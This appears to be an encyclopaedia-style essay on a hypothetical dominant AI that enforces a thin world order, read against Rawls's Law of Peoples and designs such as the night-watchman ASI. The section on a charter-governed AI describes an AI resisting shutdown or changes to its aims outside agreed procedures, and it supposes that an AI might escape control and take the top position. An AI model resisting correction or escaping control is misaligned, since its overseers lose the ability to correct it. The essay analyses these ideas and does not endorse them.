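# A tolerant minimal world order kept by a dominant AI, and Rawls's Law of Peoples as its model

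## What is a minimal world order under a dominant AI?

A minimal world order under a dominant AI is a hypothetical arrangement in which an AI too strong for any group of states to resist enforces a few worldwide rules and leaves every society to run the rest of its affairs. The rules usually proposed are a ban on wars of aggression and a short list of basic rights. The idea comes partly from speculation about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It also draws on an older argument in political philosophy about how much liberal societies should tolerate in non-liberal ones. John Rawls treated that argument most fully in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), though he wrote about a world with no supreme power.

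Suppose a country masses an army on its neighbour's border. The country has an official religion and has never held an election. The AI that keeps the peace warns its government that the invasion will fail, because the AI is far stronger than the army. If the government invades anyway, the AI disables its tanks without injuring the crews. Whether the government calls off the attack or is stopped, the AI does nothing more, and leaves the official religion's privileges and the unelected rulers in place.

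The warning and the disarming come from *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an online proposal for an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with the narrow job of maintaining world peace. The proposal's own example is Russia preparing to invade Poland. The order in the scene is minimal because the AI does nothing further after the disarming. A system that can disarm an army could presumably also force a government to hold elections, but this one does not because its rules do not cover elections.

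### Dominance, advantage and the singleton

A dominant AI is an AI system so powerful, whether acting alone or directed by others, that no combination of other actors could resist it. "The enforcer" refers to this AI in its role of upholding the worldwide rules. The capacity to do terrible damage is not enough for dominance. Several states already have that capacity through nuclear weapons, but none of them rules the others, because the others can retaliate.

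Writers on AI usually discuss this kind of dominance under the name "decisive strategic advantage". The EA Forum's encyclopaedia-style entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The entry adds that what counts as sufficient depends on the period, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) define it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Duration matters a good deal for a world order, because a five-year lead might stop a war but could not guarantee rules that societies are supposed to plan around for generations.

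An agent with such an advantage need not use it to organise the world. If it does, the standard word for the result is "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The term is deliberately broad and could apply to a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that had spread everywhere and enforced itself. According to Bostrom, all of these can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that no participant can safely leave on its own.

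Bostrom also described a minimal version, in which a superintelligent machine at the top might be almost undetectable in daily life and act "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", for instance to guarantee security. He cautioned against assuming that it would share the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as the tendency to expand their own powers, though he allowed that some singletons would. His account establishes that a modest singleton is possible, but gives no reason to think it is the more likely kind.

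### What makes an order thin

A thin order is a world order that enforces few rules and leaves all other matters to each society. How thin it is depends more on how much the rules control life within a society than on how many rules there are. A requirement that every country hold free elections is a single rule, but it would remake a great many governments. A ban on invasion barely affects life within a society, since a country can comply by keeping its army at home.

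Other security rules require an enforcer to know a lot about what a society is doing, even when the order asks very little of the society's values. To enforce a ban on engineered pandemics, somebody has to monitor laboratories. *A night-watchman ASI* concedes that this is trickier than watching for armies, but guesses that it is not very hard. Any enforcer would also have to forbid building a rival to itself, because otherwise the order would last only until somebody built one. The proposal would have the AI block training runs that might produce a comparable system, or else audit the result. Every country with an advanced computing industry would then have to accept inspection, however free it remained to choose its religion and constitution.

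### The two worries behind the idea

People who propose such an order fear a world in which nobody enforces anything. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) consider a weapon that is cheap and easy to build once someone has discovered it with the help of superintelligence. Stopping its spread could take novel and extreme forms of global agreement and surveillance. They therefore ask for "conditional stabilization": if catastrophe would follow without drastic measures, someone must be able to take those measures in time, and this may require a feasible way to establish a singleton. They assume the arrival of superintelligence for the sake of argument and do not claim to show that it is plausible.

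The form of the danger depends on who holds the technology. If many people have powerful AI, a small group could release a pathogen. If only one or two governments have it, those falling behind might start a nuclear war rather than live under an enemy. Patell and Guest share the second fear and point out that even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible, a government that believes in it could still attack to keep a rival from getting it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. Their doubt weakens, however, if a rival's AI is visibly improving itself quickly.

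The opposite worry is that the strongest enforces everything. Bostrom and colleagues note that whoever first controls a superintelligent AI might gain such an advantage that the future ends up "wholly determined by this first-mover". Bostrom's earlier note explains why that would be worse than an ordinary tyranny. When a single state ruins itself today, competitors may overtake it, outsiders may intervene, some of its people may leave, and those who stay can take hope from seeing that life is better elsewhere. Under a bad singleton, there are no outside societies to compete, intervene, take people in or give them hope. He adds that a good singleton might deliberately keep up a variety of societies to reduce this hazard. This is a prudential argument for a thin order, separate from any duty to be tolerant. It applies only in part, because a thin order leaves other societies standing as examples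 but forbids rescue by invasion, and emigration helps only if the rules protect the right to leave.

A thin order is meant to address both worries by enforcing only what prevents catastrophe. But an AI strong enough to halt any war is also strong enough to impose any creed, so the limit on its conduct must come from something other than weakness. The source of that limit depends on who, if anyone, gives the AI its orders.

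### Who directs the AI

A single state might control the dominant AI. Patell and Guest examine this case using the United States, and ask whether it could credibly promise not to use its advantage to destroy another country's independence, which they call "trampling". They find two obstacles. First, a government's behaviour while other powers can still constrain it is weak evidence of how it will behave once they can't. An aggressive leadership could act with restraint until it had the advantage and then break its word. Second, governments change, because new people take office or the same people come to want different things.

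One remedy they discuss is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI should behave. They think even a clause that insiders could easily get around would send a useful signal. A real guarantee would require AI that reliably refuses certain orders, which nobody yet knows how to build, and foreign governments would also have to confirm that no second, secret system existed. A minimal order of this kind is one government's policy, and a later government can reverse it. Control might also end up with a group smaller than a government. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of rival strategies, raises the extreme case of one person using millions of superintelligent systems to seize power.

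A coalition could direct the AI instead, and the order would then depend heavily on who its members are. The survey describes plans in which a group of democracies aligned with the United States stays ahead, uses its lead to press everyone else into a non-proliferation regime, and perhaps promotes democratic reform. Allies who agree about how to live might promote their shared values abroad, which could make the order less minimal. A coalition that includes both the United States and China would have fewer shared values to promote. *A night-watchman ASI* suggests that the AI could be the centrepiece of a treaty between these two countries. But partners who disagree may grant each other exceptions in return for consent. The proposal mentions a possible exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which it calls sad but perhaps necessary.

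In the remaining case, the AI acts on a founding charter and has no day-to-day director. The major powers agree on the charter and check that developers train the AI on it. The AI then resists attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures the powers agreed on in advance. No new president or general secretary can redirect it, but nobody can quickly correct a mistake in the charter either. The scheme also assumes that people have learned to build AI that follows the charter. If they haven't, the AI might escape control. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with superintelligence could turn the anarchy among states into a hierarchy, and that an AI that had escaped control might itself be at the top. Such an AI would look like a charter AI from the outside, since no one would be giving it orders, but no one would have agreed to its aims.

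In late 2026, people began to argue publicly about whether to give AI such a position at all. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, rejected any "handover" of society to AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, also opposes a handover, but expects strong pressure towards one and complains that ruling it out is not yet a plan. Setting up a charter AI would be a limited handover, covering force between states and whatever else the charter lists.

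### Where AI stands in late 2026

No AI system has anything like this dominance, though capabilities are rising fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyberattack test. The test took five months to build, and the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, finished it in just over five hours. The simulated network had no human defenders, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, with people still central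 to the work.

Researchers disagree about whether any AI will dominate. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if models keep improving predictably with size, data and computing power, but that this is not a given. Even superintelligence might not bring dominance. Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible, because its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that slow progress in robotics may hold back the manufacture of new weapons. They also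 rate the security of AI companies at two or three on a five-level scale, where five means withstanding the best-resourced state attackers, so a leader in AI might not keep its secrets for long.

On the other side, Rendall and colleagues compare humans guessing how superintelligence could undermine a nuclear deterrent with gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but it applies equally to confident predictions of dominance. The objections also don't apply equally to the three cases. Retaliation and espionage make it harder for one state or bloc to overpower others against their will. They matter less for an AI that the major powers build together and equip with the forces it needs, although its dominance would then begin with their consent and become independent of it only later.

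Suppose a dominant AI still existed and enforced only a short list of rules. What would justify it? Preventing war is a strong reason, but Rawls wanted nonliberal societies to count as equal members in good standing, and it is unclear what equality means among societies that one power can coerce. What would the rules contain, and would a list that starts with invasion and genocide stay short? Who would write it, and who could change it if it later needed changing? Would the people who live under the unelected rulers in the scene at the border have a complaint against the AI, which has protected them from a foreign war but not from anything their own government may do short of violating basic rights? And would the peace last because societies had come to think its terms fair, or only because no one could break it?

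## What does Rawls's Law of Peoples say, and why does it tolerate nonliberal societies?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls worked out what constitution and economy would be fair among the free and equal citizens of a single society. His Law of Peoples extends that theory to foreign affairs. It is a set of principles for judging international law, which existing law may or may not match. Rawls first presented it in an Oxford lecture, published as *The Law of Peoples* (Rawls, 1993), but was never satisfied with the result. He gave a fuller version in a book of the same name (Rawls, 1999).

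In §11.1 of *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls asks what the foreign policy of a reasonably just liberal democracy should be. Samuel Freeman (2007), in the chapter "The Law of Peoples" of his book *Rawls*, points out that this is a different task from designing an ideal constitution for the world. Rawls wants to know what terms a liberal society could fairly offer to other societies, including some whose institutions it thinks unjust. His world order consists of the terms that all these societies could accept.

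### Peoples, states and what peoples want

Rawls avoids the word "state" because of two powers that international law attached to it for three centuries after the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648). A state could go to war whenever that served its interests, and it could treat the people inside its borders largely as it liked. Rawls denies both powers in §2.2, and notes that since the Second World War international law has also tended to confine war to self-defence and has treated human rights as a limit on what governments may do at home.

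Rawls describes a liberal people in §2.1 as having a reasonably just constitutional government under its citizens' control, a population united by what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies", and a moral character. He explains this moral character by distinguishing the rational from the reasonable. Rational agents pursue their aims effectively, while reasonable ones offer others fair terms and keep to them if others do, even when breaking them would benefit them. A state may be rational and still seek territory, religious converts or glory at its neighbours' expense. A people limits itself to interests that its neighbours can satisfy at the same time: security, its own territory, its free institutions and the well-being of its citizens. It also wants other peoples to recognise it as an equal, and willingly recognises them as equals in return (§3.3).

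Real democracies often fall short of this. In §5.4 Rawls mentions that the United States overturned democracies in Chile, Guatemala and Iran, prompted by economic interests and without the public's knowledge. He also admits that conquest and immigration have mixed the populations of most democracies, so few have a common language and history. Freeman interprets the requirement of common sympathies broadly, so that a people need not be an ethnic nation. On his view, citizens with different languages and religions can form a people, as in the United States, if they share political institutions and a commitment to the same constitution.

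### How the representatives choose

To find fair principles, Rawls imagines an original position in which representatives must agree on rules without knowing facts that would tempt them to favour their own side. In the domestic version, each representative speaks for citizens and does not know their religion or their place in society. In §3.2 he uses the device again, but each representative now speaks for a whole liberal people. The representatives do not know the size of their people's territory or population, its strength relative to others, its natural resources or its level of economic development. They do know that conditions are good enough for constitutional democracy. Freeman compares them to trustees who must protect the justice of their own society's institutions and who, in that role, take no interest in how other societies fare.

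European states long claimed a right to fight for religion, dynasty, territory or glory. In §4.4 Rawls considers that right as an alternative to limiting war to self-defence, and he thinks liberal peoples would reject it because they have nothing to gain from such wars. They can get what they lack by trade, and they have no state religion to spread. Their representatives also don't know how strong their own peoples are relative to the others, so they would be foolish to permit conquest when they might be speaking for the weakest. They would reject utilitarianism too, the view that the best policy is the one with the greatest total benefit, because no people would agree in advance to bear hardships whenever another people gained more.

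The terms that Rawls believes they would accept are the eight principles of §4.1:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples must respect this.
2. Peoples keep the treaties and other commitments they make.
3. All peoples have equal standing, and only agreements that a people has itself joined can bind it.
4. Peoples do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. Peoples may fight in self-defence but may not start a war for any other reason.
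6. Peoples honour human rights.
7. Peoples observe certain limits on how they fight.
8. Peoples assist others whose unfavourable conditions prevent them from having a just or decent regime.

Rawls says his list of eight principles is incomplete and would need others for federations and fair trade. He also imagines a cooperative bank and a "Confederation of Peoples" resembling the United Nations. He qualifies some of the eight principles. The ban on intervention does not apply when a government gravely violates human rights, and the right to independence does not include a right to secede in order to subjugate others. In his view, the American South had no right to leave the Union because it left to preserve slavery.

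In the domestic case, representatives compare rival theories of justice, but here they debate only how to interpret the eight principles, which Rawls takes from the history and practice of international law. He writes that the representatives "see no reason to depart from" these principles, which Freeman calls rather mysterious. Freeman also reports that critics find the restriction arbitrary and even question-begging. The critics have a point, because the thought experiment considers hardly any alternatives and so can't show that the eight principles are better than all others. It does make it plausible that they would suit societies that want to stay independent.

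### Five kinds of society

The first round of bargaining includes only liberal peoples. To find out who else could join, Rawls sorts societies into five kinds.

| Kind of society | What marks it out | Its position under the Law of Peoples |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal people | Reasonably just constitutional democracy | Member in good standing |
| Decent people | Nonliberal, but peaceful, respectful of basic rights and willing to consult its members | Member in good standing |
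| Outlaw state | Refuses to comply, through aggression or violations of basic rights | Faces condemnation, sanctions and, in grave cases, force |
| Burdened society | Its history, culture or economy makes a liberal or decent regime very hard to achieve | Not yet a member; well-ordered peoples must assist it |
| Benevolent absolutism | Honours human rights but gives its members no meaningful political role | Not a member, but may defend itself |

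Rawls's order has rules about what happens inside a country as well as rules against invasion, so a state can be an outlaw without threatening its neighbours. In a note to §13.3 he imagines a developed society resembling the Aztecs that is harmless to all law-abiding peoples but enslaves its own lower class and uses some of its members for human sacrifice. He would first try to persuade the society that such practices exclude it from any system of cooperation. If the offences are egregious and the society does not respond to sanctions, he accepts intervention by force.

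Rawls says little about benevolent absolutisms and describes them inconsistently. He writes in the Introduction that they honour human rights, but in §8.1 that they honour "most" of them. The difference matters because a regime that honours all these rights is not open to sanctions, while one that violates some might be. On either description, benevolent absolutisms are not "well-ordered", Rawls's term for liberal and decent peoples together, because their subjects have no real say in government.

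### What makes a society decent

In §8.2 Rawls sets two criteria for a decent hierarchical society. He allows that there may be other kinds of decent society but does not describe them.

The first criterion is that the society has no aggressive aims and pursues its ends through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means. It may hold a religious doctrine that shapes its whole government, and may seek wider influence for it, provided it respects the independence of other societies and the liberties of their members.

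The second criterion concerns the society's legal system and has three parts. First, the law must secure basic rights for every member, in line with what Rawls calls a "common good idea of justice", which takes everyone's fundamental interests into account. Second, the law must impose moral duties on everyone in the territory. People must be able to recognise these duties as fitting their shared idea of justice, and must not experience them as mere commands backed by force. Third, judges and officials must sincerely and not unreasonably believe that this idea guides the law, and be willing to defend their decisions in public. A judge who knows that the courts systematically ignore a minority's rights cannot reasonably believe this.

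None of this requires elections or equal citizenship. A decent hierarchical society regards people first as members of groups, such as estates or religious communities, and consults them through those groups. Rawls invents a Muslim country called Kazanistan to show how this might work. He lists and explains the criteria for decency rather than deriving them from a definition, and leaves readers to judge them. He conjectures that most reasonable citizens of a liberal society would accept such a country as a member in good standing.

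In §8.4 Rawls brings decent peoples into the agreement. Their representatives meet in a separate original position, behind the same kind of veil of ignorance, and accept the same eight principles because they do not want aggressive war, care about the security and rights of those they represent, and value trade and assistance. Freeman notes that liberal and decent peoples never negotiate with each other at this stage, and suggests this is because a joint meeting might look like a bargain in which liberals stopped insisting on liberal rights in return for some concession. Since liberal peoples would adopt the eight principles even in a world of only liberal societies, the principles cannot be a compromise with nonliberal ones.

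In his 1993 essay, Rawls called these societies "well-ordered hierarchical societies" and described them as just. By 1999 he called them decent instead and said in §11.2 that they do not treat their members justly as free and equal citizens. This makes toleration harder to defend, because he now has to explain why liberal peoples should accept as equals societies that he considers unjust.

### The list of basic rights

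Every society must honour these basic rights: life, including the means of subsistence and security; freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation; enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought; personal property; and formal equality, so that the law treats similar cases alike. In §10.1 Rawls adds the security of ethnic groups from mass murder and genocide. The list does not include a right to vote or require equal liberty of conscience. A decent society may give one religion privileges and reserve high offices for its followers, as long as it does not persecute anyone else.

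Rawls argues that any system of social cooperation needs these rights. A society that regularly violates them runs on command and force, like a slave economy, and its victims are not cooperating. He avoids basing the rights on a theory of human nature or on equal worth before God, because many decent societies might reject such a foundation as Western. Freeman also uses the idea of cooperation to explain why the list leaves out other liberal rights. People cannot cooperate at all without the basic rights, while they need the further liberal rights to develop fully as free and equal citizens of a democracy. Freeman regards denying those further rights as a serious injustice, but a less egregious one.

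In a note to §10.2, Rawls compares his list with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948). He says Articles 3 to 18 may count as human rights proper, subject to "certain questions of interpretation". Article 3 protects life, liberty and security, and Article 5 forbids torture. He adds the rights that obviously follow from these, such as those in the conventions against genocide (1948) and apartheid (1973). He treats Article 1, which declares everyone free and equal in dignity and rights, as a liberal aspiration. Articles 22 and 23, on social security and equal pay, seem to him to presuppose particular kinds of institutions.

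Rawls stops at Article 18 of the Universal Declaration, which leaves out the rights in Articles 19 to 21 to freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and participation in government. But the articles he keeps require more than his short list of rights seems to. Article 16 gives men and women equal rights in marriage and at its dissolution, and Article 18 includes the freedom to change one's religion. Read literally, they would exclude some traditional legal systems that might otherwise count as decent. How minimal his order is therefore depends a good deal on questions of interpretation that Rawls leaves open.

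Rawls gives these rights three roles in §10.2. A society must honour them to count as decent. If it does honour them, other peoples may not forcefully intervene, which for Rawls includes diplomatic and economic sanctions as well as military force. The rights also set the limit of acceptable differences among peoples. They bind outlaw states too, whether or not anyone inside those states supports the rights.

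### The argument for toleration

In §7.1 Rawls says that tolerating a nonliberal society means not using military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make it change its ways, and also recognising it as an equal member in good standing, with the same rights and obligations as the other members. Other peoples may not coerce a benevolent absolutism that honours all the basic rights, but they need not treat it as an equal member. Decent peoples are owed both freedom from coercion and equal membership. Membership also obliges them to justify their conduct towards other peoples with reasons those peoples could share.

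Rawls begins in §7.2 with an argument against toleration that he thinks skips a step. Citizens of liberal societies agree that nonliberal societies fail to treat people as truly free and equal. Therefore, someone may say, nonliberal societies are always a proper target for some kind of sanction, and liberal foreign policy should gradually make the whole world liberal. Rawls italicizes "therefore" to mark the missing step. Whether outsiders may punish an unjust society depends on what peoples owe one another, and nobody can assume the answer before working that out.

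Rawls treats peoples as equals, so denying one of them respect requires strong reasons. Liberal peoples have such reasons in the case of an outlaw state, but the usual ones don't apply to a decent people (§7.3). A decent people protects basic rights, gives its members a substantial role in political decisions, and requires its officials to answer dissenters on the merits. Liberal peoples can still complain that it lacks equal liberty, but Rawls thinks this complaint alone is too weak to justify coercion or second-class standing.

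Rawls also argues that refusing to respect a decent people may wound its self-respect and that of its individual members, who are often attached to their culture and its public life, and may lead to great bitterness and resentment. It may also delay the change that liberals want. Decent societies can reform themselves, partly because they have to answer their own dissenters, and a society that others treat as an equal may be more likely to see the advantages of liberal institutions. Rawls believes that constitutional democracy is superior, and he says that liberals who agree should be confident enough in that belief to let other societies come to it in their own way.

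Rawls admits that a world of liberal and decent peoples is not fully just by liberal standards. He argues that mutual respect among peoples and a political climate that encourages liberal reform outweigh the lack of liberal justice inside decent societies.

The resulting policy strictly limits what governments may do. In §11.3 Rawls says that liberal governments and bodies like the United Nations should not pay decent societies to become more liberal, although private citizens may raise money for this and a decent society may ask for a loan. People remain free to criticize decent societies. Freeman adds that citizens and associations may boycott a decent society, and that a liberal government may support a democratic rebellion against an outlaw regime but not against a decent one.

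Rawls's claims about resentment and reform are predictions, and he cites no historical cases to support them in §7. Outside pressure might sometimes speed reform, and respect might help a ruling group stay comfortable. But his argument would still hold if some of these predictions failed. In §11.2 he says the reasons against sanctions go beyond the danger of making mistakes in dealing with foreigners, because decent societies have institutions that deserve respect. So in his view, an outsider who could predict the effects of every sanction would still have a reason to hold back.

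### Should the parties be persons?

The most persistent objection comes from cosmopolitans such as Charles Beitz, Andrew Kuper, Kok-Chor Tan and Simon Caney, who hold that every person has equal moral status and that borders matter only secondarily. As Freeman reports it, they argue that a theory founded on respect for free and equal persons should put persons in the international original position, where Rawls puts peoples. A representative who did not know whether she spoke for a lawyer in Norway or for a member of a religious minority barred from high office would have every reason to demand equal liberties in every country. The representative of a decent people has no such reason, because her role is to protect the society as it is.

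In his 1993 essay, Rawls saw no clear initial answer to whether one should start from the whole world, and he preferred to build on the domestic theory he already had. He added that peoples organised by governments now exist everywhere, so any feasible principles must be acceptable to the considered opinion of those peoples and their governments. He was firmer in §11.1 of the book, where he argued that a global original position would give everyone the rights of citizens in a liberal democracy, and liberal foreign policy would again become a programme for making all societies liberal. He objected that this simply assumes that only liberal societies are acceptable.

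The reply is not very convincing. Cosmopolitans do not have to assume that nonliberal societies are unacceptable, because they can derive that conclusion from the equal status of persons. They could also object that Rawls himself assumes the claims of peoples when he lets only peoples choose.

Freeman offers a better defence, arguing that membership of a society differs in kind from relations across borders. People have little choice about living under the basic rules of their own society, which the government enforces by coercion. Growing up in a society also gives them language, morality and the ability to plan a life. Relations between societies are normally voluntary and extend no further than the treaties that create them. For these reasons, the members of a society owe one another a special kind of justice, and they need political control of a territory to provide it. Freeman adds that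 Rawls does consider individuals elsewhere. Rawls's domestic theory already includes natural duties to all persons, such as mutual aid, and he still regards nonliberal societies as unjust. But it is not the job of outsiders to correct them, partly because liberal institutions seldom last where the political culture is not ready for them.

This explains well why a democracy should govern itself. It is less convincing about decent peoples, whose members do not govern themselves as equals. Outsiders who respect such a society's self-determination are respecting decisions in which some members had much less say than others. Freeman answers that Rawls is describing an ideal case, a well-ordered decent society in which everyone accepts the shared idea of justice even if they dispute particular laws. In that case, there may be nobody who would complain that toleration injures them. But any real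 society will have people who reject the official idea of justice, and the cosmopolitan objection still holds for them.

Rawls anticipated the related complaint that it is inconsistent to treat societies as equals when they do not treat their own members as equals. In §8.4 he replies that people routinely treat other bodies this way. A government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches on equal terms although only the first is hierarchical, and universities may deal with one another as equals however they choose their presidents. These examples show that the practice is consistent, but not that it is fair when applied to countries, which are much harder to leave than churches or universities. Rawls does require decent hierarchical societies to allow emigration, which reduces this difference but does not remove it.

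The comparison with toleration at home has a similar difficulty. A liberal government tolerates citizens with nonliberal beliefs on condition that they accept a liberal constitution, but Rawls also tolerates foreign societies whose constitutions are nonliberal. Freeman acknowledges that the same nonliberal beliefs can therefore make a person unreasonable in a democracy and reasonable in a decent society. He sees no inconsistency, because what counts as reasonable depends partly on the terms of cooperation in the person's own society. That makes the theory coherent, but a critic who thinks individuals have the same claims everywhere will reject the idea that reasonableness depends on one's society.

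Another objection, which needs no cosmopolitan premises, is that perhaps only liberal democracies reliably protect even the short list of basic rights. Rawls grants in a note to §9.2 that this may be true, and says he is asking only whether one can imagine a decent hierarchical society and whether one should tolerate it if it existed. In §10.1 he also concedes that if history showed hierarchical regimes to be always or nearly always oppressive, the case for liberal democracy would be made. His argument therefore applies to decent societies, if there are any, and not to autocracies that call themselves decent without meeting his criteria.

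### A vanished Westphalian world?

Allen Buchanan has charged that Rawls wrote rules for a "vanished Westphalian world", meaning a system of separate sovereign states, conventionally dated to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. He objects that Rawls pictures self-contained societies, each with one unified people, when real societies depend on a world economy and contain groups that disagree about whether they belong together.

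The charge is wrong about the legal powers that Rawls allows. He abolishes the rights at the core of the old sovereignty, which were to make war for reasons of state and to treat one's subjects at will. He also provides for international organisations and fair standards of trade. Freeman compares the closed society of Rawls's domestic theory to the perfectly competitive market in economics, a simplification made to isolate a problem and relaxed afterwards. Freeman also argues that trade bodies and similar institutions are secondary, since they come from agreements among societies that already have their own laws of property and contract. If these institutions became extensive enough, he says, Rawls's view would not rule out further standards of justice for them.

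Part of the charge remains, since Freeman himself concedes that global capitalism has created ways of escaping political control and that corporations can extract onerous terms from poor countries. A poor country that needs the work is hardly a voluntary partner in the ordinary sense. The problem of divided populations also remains. Rawls starts with peoples who have common sympathies, hoping that principles for this simple case will help with harder ones (§2.1), and he says little about a country in which two groups each claim to be a people.

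Freeman's defence also depends on relations between peoples normally being voluntary. This is why he can treat justice among peoples as less demanding than justice among citizens, who have no choice about living under their society's basic rules. A dominant AI that no society could resist or leave would likewise impose its rules on societies without giving them a choice.

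## Which designs for a limited AI peacekeeper have been proposed?

Rawls expected peoples to uphold the Law of Peoples themselves, through self-defence, sanctions and, in grave cases, intervention. A limited AI peacekeeper would take over much of that work. Its designers must decide what it forbids, what it watches, how it enforces its rules, who may change them and whether its job ever ends. The two designs that address these questions most directly are named after the "night-watchman state" of Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher and one of Rawls's best-known critics.

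### From Nozick to the AI Nanny

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick defended a state that only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. He thought such a state would also make a good "framework for utopia". Because no single way of life suits everyone, he argued, people should be free to found communities on whatever principles they like and to leave the ones they dislike. A commune could abolish private property among its members, although the state around it could not. Nozick tolerates illiberal communities because their members chose them. Rawls's reason for tolerating decent peoples is different, since most of their members never chose their society. He tolerates these societies because they protect their members' basic rights and consult them.

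Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, gave an AI a similar role in 2001. In his "Sysop" scenario (short for "system operator"), a superintelligence manages all the matter within its reach, roughly as an operating system manages a computer. People can do what they like with their own share, but any attempt to harm someone else without consent fails. The AI has to be present everywhere to enforce even these very few rules.

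About a decade later the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", mainly to delay dangerous technologies, including stronger AI, until people understood them better. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and connected to worldwide surveillance. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

In "Archipelago", a 2014 thought experiment that doesn't involve AI, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines enough empty islands for every group to found a society under its own rules. A central government stops the islands from attacking one another and guarantees that anyone can leave, including by making sure that children learn about the other islands. This guarantee requires the central government to oversee what happens inside every society, since a cult that hides the outside world from its children would break the rules without harming any neighbour.

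*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) came from the same group of ideas. One reader recommended Tim Underwood's novel *The Accord*, which portrays an Archipelago-like world with a night-watchman AI permanently in charge. After writing the post, its author learned that the AI researchers Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022, under almost the same name.

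### The night-watchman ASI

The author, who works on aligning AI (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), wrote the post after a week's visit to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought did not endorse it. The proposal best suits a world in which the United States and China are racing, superintelligence is a year or two away, and researchers have basically worked out how to align it. One reader called that last assumption massive, and asked why anyone who had solved alignment would settle for a limited peacekeeper when they could build an AI to make the world flourish. The author would presumably answer that rival powers can agree on peace more easily than on what flourishing is.

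The watchman's main duty is to prevent invasions and large catastrophes. *A night-watchman ASI* counts genocide and engineered pandemics among the catastrophes, and leaves one-off murders and other small crimes to national governments. The ban on violence therefore covers a government that sets out to exterminate a minority at home as well as one that invades its neighbour. Another reader asked what would happen if the threatened minority then tried to secede, and whether the watchman would step in itself or let other countries do so, but the proposal does not settle this.

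The watchman must also protect its own position, so it blocks or audits rival systems. To keep this from holding back AI forever, the author would have it improve itself or build stronger successors, so that it can safely let others build stronger systems too. The author tentatively suggests that it earn the resources it needs for this in the world economy, but it would then be inspecting some of its own competitors.

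So far this is Nozick's minimal state on a world scale. It protects people from violence and preserves the monopoly on force that lets it do so. The remaining duties go further, and one is to stop countries from claiming parts of space too early. The author imagines that in 1700 England had given each of the other major powers a part of Canada in exchange for the whole galaxy beyond Earth. Nobody today should feel bound by such a treaty, because those governments did not speak for later generations and did not know what they were giving away. If Singapore now bought a large part of the reachable universe and launched probes to settle it, the watchman would stop the probes.

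A reader replied that nobody would need a watchman for this, since the world would ignore an absurd old claim. Spain and Portugal often renegotiated the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly found lands between them in 1494, and most other countries ignored it. This is a fair point about claims on paper, but it is less reassuring once the claimant's probes have arrived and built defences.

The watchman would also prevent underhanded negotiation. In the author's example, the United States could not threaten to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal. But as the same reader objected, most negotiation uses some kind of leverage, and few governments would let an AI decide which kinds are fair.

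The watchman's duty to prevent lock-in has the most serious consequences for toleration, but the author gives it only a couple of sentences. One type of lock-in the author names is entrenched, AI-enforced authoritarianism. Unelected rulers whom the AI had protected from invasion could start using AI to make their own removal impossible. If they honoured basic rights, Rawls would forbid other peoples to coerce them, even if he would deny them membership in good standing, yet the night watchman might have to act against them. The author does not say how it would distinguish an entrenched autocracy from an ordinary one, or what it would do about it, so it is unclear whether the order would be minimal at all.

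Changing these duties would require a consensus of the world's major powers, who could also agree to retire the watchman. The author would not name the United States and China in the amendment rule, since they may not matter in a hundred years, and compares naming them to a treaty still in force that gave great power to the Vatican. For unclear cases, the author suggests a panel of people or AIs, a simulation of what such a panel would agree on, or the bargain the world powers would strike, weighted by their relative power.

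### Three claims for the night watchman

The author argues that some version of the watchman could win the support of every major power, would keep humanity safe in the short run, and would lock in almost nothing.

The author bases the claim about support on a comparison with the founding of the United States. The states disagreed about representation and the slave trade, but all of them gained so much from a union that many different compromises would have been better than none. The comparison is less comforting than the author intends, because the states settled the dispute over the slave trade by barring Congress from banning it before 1808, and the people harmed by that compromise had no part in making it. The possible exemption for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would similarly leave the people of Taiwan unprotected so that others could agree on their own protection.

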